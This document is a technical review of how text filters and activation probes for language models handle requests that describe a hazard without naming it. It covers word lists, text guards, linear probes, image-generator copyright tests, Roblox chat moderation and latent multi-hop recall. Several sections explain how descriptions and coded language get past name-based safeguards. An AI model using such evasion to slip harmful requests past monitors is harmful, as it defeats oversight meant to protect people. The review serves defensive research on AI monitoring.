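# Text filters and activation probes for requests that describe a hazard without naming it

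## How the two kinds of filter work, and what counts as an indirect reference

A safety filter for a large language model is a program that checks users' requests or the model's replies and flags material that could help someone cause serious harm. Developers run filters alongside the model because training it to refuse dangerous requests is not reliable enough on its own. Most filters read text, but a newer kind, the probe, reads the numbers the model computes internally while processing a request.

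A filter that blocks any request containing the word "Paris" will pass a question about how many people live in the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, because the word never appears. The same gap becomes a safety problem when a request indirectly describes a dangerous substance or a person someone means to hurt. Researchers have only partly tested whether a probe would close this gap better than a text filter does, mostly by studying related questions.

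### Describing a thing and hinting at an aim

The Eiffel Tower question is a case of indirect reference: it picks out a thing by description instead of by name. Indirect phrasing is something else. There the user implies the aim of the request instead of stating it, whether or not anything goes unnamed. A request for help with a trip can have either feature, both or neither:

| | Aim stated | Aim implied |
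|---|---|---|
| **City named** | "Plan a birthday weekend in Paris for my sister." | "My sister turns forty on Saturday, and Paris is only two hours away by train." |
| **City described** | "Plan a birthday weekend for my sister in the city where the Eiffel Tower stands." | "My sister turns forty on Saturday, and the city where the Eiffel Tower stands is only two hours away by train." |

A filter needs a fact about a tower to connect the description with Paris. Facts about the tower don't help it treat the remark about a sister's birthday as a request for a travel plan, because that requires inferring a purpose from circumstances. A filter could therefore do well at either task and badly at the other.

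Most published tests vary how a request is phrased. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, put 647 harmful requests into three versions that ask for the same thing but differ in explicitness, meaning how directly the wording states the aim, from implying it to stating it outright. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, varied explicitness in instructions for kitchen robots. They kept the wording of the task and its objects identical and changed only how openly the story about why someone wants the task done reveals the harm. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, varied surface wording and persuasive framing.

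Few tests remove the name from a request. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) did so in a harmless setting in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. They asked about Wikipedia subjects by alias, by description or with the name masked, to check whether a model had really forgotten them. Because such tests are rare, results from tests that only change a request's phrasing apply to indirect references only by analogy. The analogy is weakest when recognizing the subject depends entirely on recalling a fact.

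### Filters that read text

A surface-level filter takes only text as input. The word "surface" refers to this input, not to how much the filter can infer from the text.

The simplest text filter compares each request with a list of forbidden terms and flags any match. It takes very little compute, and anyone can check why it flagged a request. However, it misses any request that describes a hazard without using a listed term, and it flags harmless requests that share a word with harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's account of filters it built for its Claude models, gives the example of a filter that should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. A word list containing "mustard" would flag both.

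A word-frequency classifier weighs words instead of forbidding them. The usual weighting is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

weight of term t in request x = (number of times t occurs in x) × log(N / n)

Here N is the number of requests in the training set and n is the number of those that contain t. Nearly every request contains "the", so its weight is close to log 1, which is zero. If 10 requests out of 10,000 contain "Eiffel", each occurrence counts for log 1,000, or about 6.9. The classifier multiplies every weight by a coefficient learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. Mishra and colleagues count two-word sequences as well as single words, so "Eiffel Tower" is its own term. Such a classifier may flag the question about the tower if the requests about Paris in its training set often mentioned the tower too. It has learned which words tend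 to appear in requests about Paris, but it does not work out which city a description fits. A description that uses other landmarks may therefore contain no terms that it associates with Paris.

A text guard is a language model trained or instructed to label text safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) established this approach at Meta in *Llama Guard*. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and replies, and kept the rest for testing. Meta's red team, staff who test models by trying to misuse them, had labelled the set. On each run the guard receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the model's. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as a score. Later guards of this type include Llama Guard 3, WildGuard,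 Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons over a written policy. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, turned Google's ordinary Gemini models into filters without special training, by putting a fixed instruction in front of each request and reading the verdict.

Text filters can do more than match words, so that is not what separates them from probes. A text guard may well recognise the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, since its training text will have mentioned the fact many times. How well a guard handles such indirect references depends largely on how its knowledge compares with that of the model it protects, and developers tend to choose small guards to save money. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models, to guard the much larger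 Claude Opus 4. A guard can also know the relevant fact but not use it, if the harmful examples in its training nearly always named the hazard.

Text filters can check the model's reply as well as the request, which helps them catch indirect references. A chatbot that answers the question about the Eiffel Tower will probably begin with something like "Paris has about two million inhabitants". The reply names what the request only described, so even a word list would catch it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) built a related defence in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*. They used a language model to infer a prompt that could have led to a given reply, and the inferred prompt tended to reveal an intent that the original had concealed.

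An output classifier reads only the reply, so it can miss an answer like "About two million", which fully answers the question but names nothing. An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Llama Guard's check on replies already receives the whole conversation. Cunningham and colleagues built a version that judges the request alone and then, while the model is writing, judges each new batch of text in light of everything before it. They found that some disguised requests that a request filter had missed often became detectable once the model began to respond.

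A filter on replies can act only after the model has started to help, so speed matters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that labels the request and then each token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. It labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as soon as the model produces it, so the surrounding software can stop a reply partway through.

### Filters that read activations

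A representation-level filter takes the internal activations of the model it protects as input. A text guard is still a surface-level filter, because it computes its own activations from the text.

Activations arise as follows. A language model cuts its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and these vectors are the activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, set out the step from one layer to the next, which in simplified notation is

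h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + attention(t, ℓ) + MLP(t, ℓ)

where h(t, ℓ) is the activation for token t at layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from token t and the tokens before it. The MLP term, the output of a small neural network inside the layer, transforms what has gathered at that position.

Information flows only forwards through the text. In "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands", the activations at "stands" can hold information about the tower, but those at "city" cannot, because the tower comes later. Many probes therefore read the last token of the request, where the activations can reflect all of it. Chat software also adds a few formatting tokens after the user's words, and a probe placed there may pick up something different.

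The standard probe is linear. It gives request x the score

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

where h(x) is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. With three numbers in place of thousands, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and b = −0.3 give a score of 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. A training program sets w and b by working through labelled requests and adjusting the values until harmful requests mostly score high and harmless ones low. A TF-IDF classifier can use exactly the same sum, applied to word weights instead of activations. Mishra and colleagues exploit this: they train their text classifiers on the same examples as their probes, so that a difference in results tells them something about the value of the activations.

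Probes also differ in how they weight tokens. Kramár and colleagues describe one that averages the score over every token and another that learns how much weight to give each token. A third design uses only the highest-scoring tokens, so that the rest of a long document does not dilute the score of a short harmful passage. The choice could matter for indirect reference, where only half a dozen words of a request may point to the hazard.

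Researchers can also find a useful direction without fitting any weights. They average the activations of some harmful requests, average those of some harmless ones, and subtract:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This difference-of-means direction, v, points from the harmless average μ⁻ to the harmful average μ⁺, and v · h(x) measures how far a new request lies along it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed such a direction at the last token of the user's instruction.

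They also proposed Latent Guard, a filter that compares a request with both averages. In the form that Mishra and colleagues give, its score is

LG(x) = average over all layers ℓ of [ cos(h_ℓ(x), μ_ℓ⁺) − cos(h_ℓ(x), μ_ℓ⁻) ]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. Suppose that at some layer a request has a cosine of 0.62 with the harmful average and 0.55 with the harmless one. That layer contributes the difference, 0.07. The filter flags the request if the average difference over layers is zero or more, meaning that the request resembles the harmful examples at least as much as the harmless ones. In the original recipe, as Mishra and colleagues reproduce it, the harmful and harmless averages each come from only 100 requests. Karne uses a variant that averages over a selected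 band of layers.

A concept feature is a direction in activation space that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as a particular city. Researchers find these features using dictionary learning, which breaks activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once.

Probes add little computation because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway and that are normally "used, then discarded", as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a second language model of comparable ability to read all the traffic could double the running cost. However, only someone with access to a model's internals can use a probe, and developers have to fit one to each model separately, whereas the same text guard can work with many models.

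### Thresholds, recall and false alarms

Except for the word list, these filters generally produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a request is flagged. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. Karne sets each filter's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and keeps that threshold for every later test. This prevents a filter from looking better just because it flags more requests overall.

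AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a filter ranks requests without depending on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing filters. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A filter with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the threshold a developer chooses. Suppose every harmful request scores above 95% of harmless requests but below the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, but if the developer sets the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless requests, the filter catches no harmful ones.

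Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary traffic, so even a filter with a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. If 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 9 of them and flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,000 false alarms for the same 9 catches, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.0009% for half of the flags to be correct. Recall and AUROC don't reflect this problem because neither depends on how common harmful requests are. Developers can reduce it with a cascade, in which a filter that uses little compute screens every request and passes suspicious ones to a filter that uses more, instead of refusing them.

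A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless requests are used to measure it. A threshold that flags 1% of general conversation may flag far more of the questions chemistry students or nurses ask, since these share so much vocabulary with dangerous ones. Kramár and colleagues chose computer security for their tests partly because people who defend systems ask for many of the same things as people who attack them. A mismatch between the data used to develop a filter and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift, and it affects recall as well as false alarms.

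### What a description might leave in the activations

When asked how many people live in the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model can first identify the city and then recall its population. If it does this before it replies, its activations should contain a representation of Paris, even though the request never names the city. Researchers have looked for this intermediate step using questions that leave the linking entity unnamed, as in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). A probe trained on requests that name Paris might then respond to one that only describes it. This hypothesis makes probes interesting for detecting indirect references.

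The hypothesis could fail even if the model does recall the city. The probes described above detect harm in general, so the unnamed concept has to shift the activations along the direction that the probe measures. If that direction mostly tracks blunt wording, the probe may miss the concept even when it is present. A text guard might also resolve the description, in which case reading the model's internals would give the probe no advantage. A direct test would keep the aim of each request equally plain and change only whether the request names the thing or describes it. If the hypothesis holds, replacing names with descriptions should reduce a probe's recall less than a text guard's at the same false-positive rate.

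## What happens when a filter looks for names

Studies of image generators come close to this test. A user may name a cartoon character or describe it, and either way clearly wants a picture of it. Other researchers have studied how people in online chats and posts refer to things that a moderator might block. None of this work tests a probe, but it shows how much protection a filter loses when it depends on names.

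### Copyrighted characters and celebrities

In 2024, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 blocked prompts that named a copyrighted character but still drew some of the same characters from descriptions. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported this gap in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, then measured it on unfiltered models that they could run themselves. They chose 50 famous characters, including Mario and Batman, and had GPT-4 describe each one's appearance in about 60 words without giving the name. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, judged whether each picture showed a recognisable copyrighted character. It agreed with the majority of six human judges on 82.5% of a sample of 200 pictures. In the main tests, the image model Playground v2.5 produced an average of 30.3 of the 50 characters when the prompt gave the name, and 21 when it gave only the description.

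They also tested two defences. The first was prompt rewriting, which DALL·E already used, where a language model replaces the user's prompt with a more generic one. The second was a negative prompt, a separate piece of text that steers the image model away from whatever it mentions. For named characters, rewriting cut the count from 30.3 to 14.3, and adding a negative prompt with the character's name and ten associated words cut it to 4.3. For described characters, a negative prompt with just the name cut the count from 21 to 10.3.

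Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, tested three image models on descriptions of the same 50 characters, each about 50 words long. They added a defence that makes 20 pictures from varied rewrites of the prompt and shows the user only the most typical one, since a picture of a distinctive character should stand out from the rest. The table gives the average number of characters, out of 50, that appeared across three runs.

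| Prompt gives | Defence | Playground v2.5 | PixArt-α | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | 39.3 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| Name | Rewriting and negative prompt | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Name | Both, plus picking the most typical picture | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Description | None | 13.3 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Description | Rewriting and negative prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Description | Both, plus picking the most typical picture | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

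Descriptions worked less well than names in both studies, but without a defence they still produced at least a quarter of the characters. Playground v2.5 generated fewer characters from descriptions in the later test than in the earlier one (13.3 compared with 21), perhaps because the descriptions were shorter and a different model, GPT-4o, checked the pictures.

The results for described characters make the defences look better than they would be in practice, because both studies put the correct name in the negative prompt even when the user had only described the character. In a real system, another program would first have to work out who the user meant, which is the hard part of screening an indirect reference.

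Commercial systems still showed the same gap in 2026. In a March study for Sony AI, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 11 commercial image generators and 3 models that they ran themselves. Their 1,809 prompts covered 201 celebrities, superheroes, cartoon and video-game characters, and company logos. A third of the prompts named the subject, and the rest only described it or listed its visual features.

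The three strictest systems, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of the prompts that gave a name. Most of the named prompts they let through asked for logos, so they refused nearly every prompt that named a person or character. The 14 generators refused an average of only 7–8% of descriptions, though this average includes the three self-run models, which never refused anything. Between 27% and 28% of the descriptions produced a picture with recognisable content. This last range is rough, because the model that checked the pictures correctly judged only 68% of a separate set of labelled images.

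Some systems caught many descriptions. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half of the prompts. If it refused 80% of the third that gave names, it must have refused roughly 35% of the others. An outside user sees only the refusal, so the test can't show how a system caught a description. A filter may have understood the prompt, or it may have recognised the subject in the finished picture.

A filter that inspects the picture has the same advantage as one that reads a chatbot's reply, but it can raise many false alarms. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) reports a test of this approach on five characters. In one set-up, the filter found 80–100% of the pictures that showed a given character, but only 40–65% of its flags were correct.

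Hoag and colleagues found that, across named and described prompts combined, the generators refused celebrity prompts less often than those in most other categories, yet produced by far the fewest recognisable pictures from them. Part of the reason may be that a few dozen words can specify a character's costume much better than a celebrity's face. These tests used descriptions of appearance, but someone asking a chatbot about a person would be more likely to mention a job, a relative or a well-known act.

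Describing a character's appearance also gives the image model part of the answer. A model asked to draw a red cap, a moustache and blue overalls may draw Mario without first identifying him. The question about the Eiffel Tower doesn't give a chatbot this kind of help. The image results therefore show that descriptions get past filters that look for names, but they provide little evidence about whether a model recalls the name internally.

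### Game chat and coded language

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces unsafe chat text with hash signs before other players see it. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied the text that remained visible. They made 336 hours of screen recordings on public servers of four games in 2024 and 2025, and used text-recognition software to extract 2.04 million messages from about 105,000 users. Roblox had masked part or all of 88,273 messages, about 4%.

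To find harmful messages that the filter had missed, the researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, label each block. It flagged 7,254 blocks. The largest categories, which overlap, were profanity (1,425), bullying and harassment (1,350), grooming (attempts to win a child's trust to exploit them; 1,255), sexual content (1,231), and threats or violence (923). The researchers read 440 of the flagged blocks and judged 322 of them unsafe.

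These findings don't give an exact failure rate for Roblox. On 2,000 human-labelled conversations, the language model flagged 71% of the unsafe ones, and only 31% of its flags were correct. The researchers also stopped reading each category once no new patterns appeared, so their 440 conversations are not a random sample.

The filter usually masked common swear words. It did much worse when harm emerged over a conversation, for instance when a series of friendly questions led a child to reveal personal details. That is a case of indirect phrasing rather than of describing something without naming it. Kaushik and Hasan also examined 12,612 messages to see how 94 users responded after Roblox had masked something they wrote. Some users described a thing whose name the filter had blocked, but most of the techniques changed the spelling or layout of the blocked text. Roblox's filter sometimes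 masked whole phrases, and the company's documentation describes an AI system that takes context into account, so it was not a simple word list.

The closest published description of indirect reference to people is in *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a study of coded language in social media. It sorts coded expressions into 11 classes and 33 narrower types according to how a reader recovers the meaning. One type, the attribute-based alias, identifies a particular person, company or product by a prominent feature such as appearance, role or reputation, as in "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos. These aliases are grouped with nicknames. Phrases that describe a thing by what it does or how people use it are in another class, with euphemisms and vague hints, so indirect reference as defined in this report covers parts of two classes.

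The researchers tested how well language models find such expressions in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, which two trained annotators had labelled by hand. Each model worked from written instructions and four examples, with or without a list of the classes. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were:

| Measure | Without the classes | With the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with an alias or nickname that it flagged (29 posts) | 62% | 100% |
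| Individual aliases and nicknames that it marked (32 expressions) | 59% | 91% |
| Posts with a descriptive phrase, euphemism or vague hint that it flagged (135 posts) | 65% | 76% |
| Posts without coded language that it wrongly flagged | 7% | 10% |

A capable model missed more than a third of the posts with aliases until its instructions listed what to look for. This suggests that a model may miss an alias even when it can identify who the description fits, unless it is prompted to treat the description as significant. But 29 posts is a small sample, and the annotators used the same classes that the instructions listed, which may have improved the model's results with those instructions. The test also counted harmless uses of coded language. People use such language to discuss sensitive subjects safely as well as to hide abuse, and the researchers warn against treating a flag as proof of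 harm.

### Why a longer word list does not solve the problem

When a description gets past a word list, the developer can add the words it used, but the same thing can be described in indefinitely many other ways. Suppose 20 facts about Paris are well known and any two of them are enough to identify the city. If a writer can word each fact in ten ways, the 190 possible pairs give 19,000 descriptions. Longer descriptions add many more, and so does each new event in the city. A name has only a few common forms and misspellings, which is why Kaushik and Hasan still recommend pattern matching for altered spellings. It is fast and takes little compute, so developers can reserve language models for harder cases.

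The words in a description are also mostly ordinary. He and colleagues found that "videogame" and "plumber" were enough to produce Mario consistently. A filter that blocked "plumber" would also block a request for a picture for a plumbing firm's website. Blocking only prompts that contain both words would block fewer harmless requests, but it would miss every description of Mario that uses other words.

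If a developer blocks 50 ordinary words that each appear in 0.1% of harmless requests, and the words rarely appear together, the filter will flag about 5% of harmless requests. That is five times the rate that Karne allowed when setting thresholds. It might be acceptable in a game chat, where unsafe messages are common and masking a harmless word does little damage. Requests for help with a weapon are much rarer, so nearly all the flags would be false. Missing such a request could also do far more harm than letting through a swear word or a picture of Mario. Miss rates and false-alarm rates that suit copyright or profanity filters may therefore be unacceptable for dangerous requests.

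A filter that learns weights for words works only a little better than one that blocks them. Firoozfar and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier on labelled posts and tested it on posts built around different keywords. It found 63% of the posts with coded language, close to the 60% that GPT-5.4 found without the list of classes. But it wrongly flagged 28% of the other posts, four times GPT-5.4's rate.

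Text filters that compare meanings can do much better. He and colleagues tested two of them on 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary image prompts. The first used a language model to check whether the prompt resembled any copyrighted character. It caught 94% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary prompts. The second converted each prompt into a vector representing its meaning and searched for a close match in a database of character descriptions. It caught 91% and wrongly flagged 4%. The second filter still relies on a list, but it can match a description that shares few words with any entry.

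These results mean that the failure of name matching isn't enough to justify using a probe, because a text guard that classifies requests by meaning may catch much of what name matching misses. But the test was fairly easy, because the characters were famous and the researchers chose ordinary prompts that were unlikely to raise copyright problems. A harder test would include near misses, such as a request for an original character who is a plumber with a moustache.

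## Whether a model represents something it knows only by description

The argument for using probes on indirect references assumes that a model forms an internal representation of a thing when it reads a description of it. Researchers have tested this assumption with songs, countries and household objects. Such representations do form, but not for every fact or in every model, and they can be hard to read.

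### Recalling a name that the question leaves out

A person completing the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" would first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name, Lula. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts, and they call Stevie Wonder the bridge entity because he connects them. His name isn't in the question, so if the activations contain it, the model must have supplied it.

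Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for such names in three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used 45,595 two-hop questions that combine facts in 52 different ways. For each question they took the activations at the last token of the description ("the singer of 'Superstition'") and passed them through the model's output step. Normally this step comes after the final layer and turns activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Applying it early, a technique known as the logit lens, gives a rough idea of which words the activations favour at that layer. Their internal recall score is

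recall(ℓ) = log P(first token of "Stevie Wonder" | h(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the activation vector at the end of the description in layer ℓ.

The score means little by itself, because some names are more common than others. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each question with a near copy that describes someone else, changing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model identifies the singer, the score for "Stevie Wonder" should be higher with the original wording. It would be higher half the time by chance.

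They also tested whether the model uses the name. They nudged the activations in the direction that raised the recall score, then checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the question names Stevie Wonder. The table shows how often each test succeeded at the best layer.

| Test (chance is 50%) | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
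| Recall is higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Strengthening recall brings the answer closer | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models recalled the missing name more reliably but were no better at using it. Recall also depended heavily on the kind of fact. When the question asked for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the largest model's recall of the country was higher than with a different anthem in every case, and higher than with a different relation in 89% of cases. Of the 52 kinds of question, 34 showed higher recall in more than 80% of cases in that model when compared with a changed anthem or its equivalent, and 38 did when compared with a changed relation.

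These percentages count any rise in the score, however small. An increase in the probability of "Stevie" from 0.1% to 0.2% would count as a success, although such a weak signal would be hard to use in a filter. On the other hand, the score measures only one token at one position, so it misses a name that the model represents in another form. Yang and colleagues note that their results may be a lower bound for this reason.

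### Shortcuts, new facts and longer chains

A model might also complete the sentence correctly without representing Stevie Wonder, if "Superstition" and "Lula" often appeared together in its training text. The same researchers later built a set of questions that leaves out cases where this could have happened. The best models could still combine two facts they had learned without writing out any steps, but they answered about 80% of the questions correctly when the bridge entity was a country and only 5% when it was a year. It is unclear whether their success rate for dangerous substances and private individuals would be closer to the rate for countries or the rate for years.

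How a model learned a fact may matter too. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught models invented facts through fine-tuning, or extra training after the main run. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but when a question required two of these facts and the model had to answer immediately, accuracy was no better than chance.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training such silent combination takes. They trained small models from scratch on facts about 500 fictional people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, a model answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. With the same number of training questions, accuracy was only 2.5% for three hops and 2% for four. The model needed ten times as many questions to learn three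 hops and a hundred times as many to learn four.

The number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of hops because the number of possible combinations of relations does. Twenty relations give 400 possible pairs, 8,000 triples and 160,000 sequences of four. When the researchers restricted the first two relations in a four-hop question to one option each, the original 20,000 examples were enough. Teaching easier questions first also reduced the number needed for four hops, from a hundred times the original amount to five times.

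Identifying "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" takes one fact, and answering a question about that city takes another. Some descriptions require more facts, such as "the capital of the country that won the 1998 football World Cup", which takes two to identify as Paris. Yao and colleagues' models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the newest commercial models can answer some questions that chain four or five facts without writing out intermediate steps. Results from 2024 therefore probably understate how often a current model identifies what a description refers to without writing out its reasoning.

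### Where the name becomes readable

A probe reads particular tokens at particular layers, so it matters where in the activations the name appears. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced this in GPT-J and Llama 3, using questions of two to four hops. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies one token's activations into a placeholder in a separate prompt. That prompt consists of short definitions, so the model continues by defining whatever the copied activations represent. If it writes about Stevie Wonder, the activations probably represented him.

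For two-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable at the last token of the starting name ("Superstition" in the example) at layer 4.6 of 32, on average. At the last token of the question, it became readable only at layer 11.8, and in four-hop questions the first bridge entity became readable only at layer 19.4. A probe that reads the question's last token in an early layer could therefore miss a name that is already readable at an earlier token.

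In four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the last token by layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity was readable at the starting name. Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers recall many associated facts at once and later layers pick out what the answer needs, so models do not always work through a chain of facts in sequence. This matters for probes because a model might sometimes reach an answer by association, with little dependence on the entity that the description picks out. The researchers found signs that such direct recall had more influence in GPT-J, the weaker model, and on longer chains.

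The models often answered incorrectly even when they had learned every separate fact a question required. Llama 3 answered only 1,214 of 2,508 such questions correctly (48%), and GPT-J answered 408 of 1,250 (33%). Entities further along the chain were less readable when the models answered incorrectly than when they answered correctly.

Yao and colleagues found, by contrast, that bridge entities were readable in their small models and that the models relied on them. They trained linear probes to identify each bridge entity in four-hop questions, with chance accuracy of 1%. The probes could consistently identify all the entities only at the token immediately before the answer, which came after the question, at the end of a short "Answer:" label. A probe that stopped at the user's last word would have found little. When the researchers replaced the activations at the token before the answer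 with ones from a question where a single bridge entity differed, the correct answer became less likely. The first entity mattered mainly in the first layer, the second in layers two and three, and later ones deeper in the model.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides evidence from Anthropic's commercial Claude models. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which improves on the logit lens by allowing for changes in how successive layers encode information. For each layer, the researchers averaged across 1,000 texts to estimate how a small change in the activations affects the words the model produces from then on. They could then list the words that a given set of activations tends to make the model produce.

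In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers, though the model wrote none of these words. In another example, the lens picked up a protein's function when the prompt contained only its sequence. This is close to indirect reference, since the model had to recognise something from its properties.

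The researchers also edited the representations they found. They asked Claude to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they swapped the "soccer" direction in its activations for the "rugby" direction, Claude reported rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Anthropic adds in its summary of the work that once "France" is active in this part of the model, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent.

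Two of the study's findings suggest that the lens would be harder to use in a filter. The lens is most reliable for concepts that fit in a single token, but the names of many chemicals and people take several. Its readings also depend on the task. The researchers gave Claude the same passage twice, asking it once to predict the next word and once to name that word's part of speech. Claude predicted an adjective in the first case, but "adjective" appeared among the top readings only in the second. A model can evidently use a property without its label becoming readable, and the same might be true of a described object if the user's question doesn't require its name.

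### "Before the Word": 200 everyday objects

Two-hop questions require a model to resolve a description and then use the result. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (November 2026) focused on the first step by giving small models descriptions of everyday objects and looking for the objects' names in the models' activations. The study covered 200 objects and tested Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. Each object had a newly written description and a paraphrase, and 177 also had a definition from WordNet, a lexical database. A text search found the object's name in one WordNet definition but in none of the new descriptions or paraphrases.

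Each prompt ended with "This object is called", and the main measurements used the activations at "called". The study combined three measures:

- **Similarity** compares these activations with those the model computes when the prompt gives the object's name instead of a description. The correct name competes with ten others of similar length and familiarity. The score is 1 divided by the correct name's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. Guessing would average 0.27.
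- **Patchscopes** copies the activations into a separate prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' work, and ranks the same eleven names by how likely the model is to produce them.
- **Activation patching** copies the activations into a naming prompt that has no real description and records how likely the correct name becomes. The gain is the improvement over copying activations from the description of a different object. It is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

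One version of activation patching copied the activations of every token in the description, and the other copied only those at "called". The table gives results for the newly written descriptions.

| Result | Qwen2-0.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects the model named correctly | 30 | 148 | 138 |
| Similarity, best layer (chance 0.27) | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Patchscopes, best layer (chance 0.27) | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
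| Whole description copied, halfway through the layers: gain over unrelated objects | 7.54 | 13.82 | 16.61 |
| Same, gain over a similar object | 1.34 | 3.05 | 3.86 |
| One token copied, halfway: gain over unrelated objects | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Same, gain over a similar object | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| One token copied, three quarters of the way: gain over unrelated objects | 4.58 | 5.73 | 13.11 |
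| Same, gain over a similar object | 0.70 | 0.81 | 4.28 |

Cárdenas Piepereit decided in advance to count name information as present if patching had a significant effect and either similarity or Patchscopes passed its own test within two layers of that effect. All nine combinations met this standard through patching and similarity, while Patchscopes stayed near chance.

The large gains from copying the whole description are unsurprising, because copying the activations of every token is close to pasting the description into the new prompt. The correct name was therefore almost certain to beat the name of an unrelated object. The comparison with a similar object is more informative, and its gains were much smaller, though still positive halfway through the layers.

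Copying one token tests whether information about the name is concentrated at that token, where a simple probe could read it. Halfway through the layers, the effect was weak. Even the largest gain, 0.15 nats, makes the correct name only about 16% more likely. Three quarters of the way through, the effect was strong in all three models, including in the comparison with a similar object. A last-token probe might therefore work in the later layers of these models but fail in the middle ones.

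In a follow-up check, Cárdenas Piepereit removed from the activations the directions most closely tied to the name as a word, and the similarity scores hardly changed. In SmolLM2 the best score went from 0.903 to 0.896. The activations therefore seem to resemble those for the named object in ways that go beyond the model preparing to output its name. This is encouraging for probes, because a probe for dangerous subjects would need that kind of resemblance more than the spelling.

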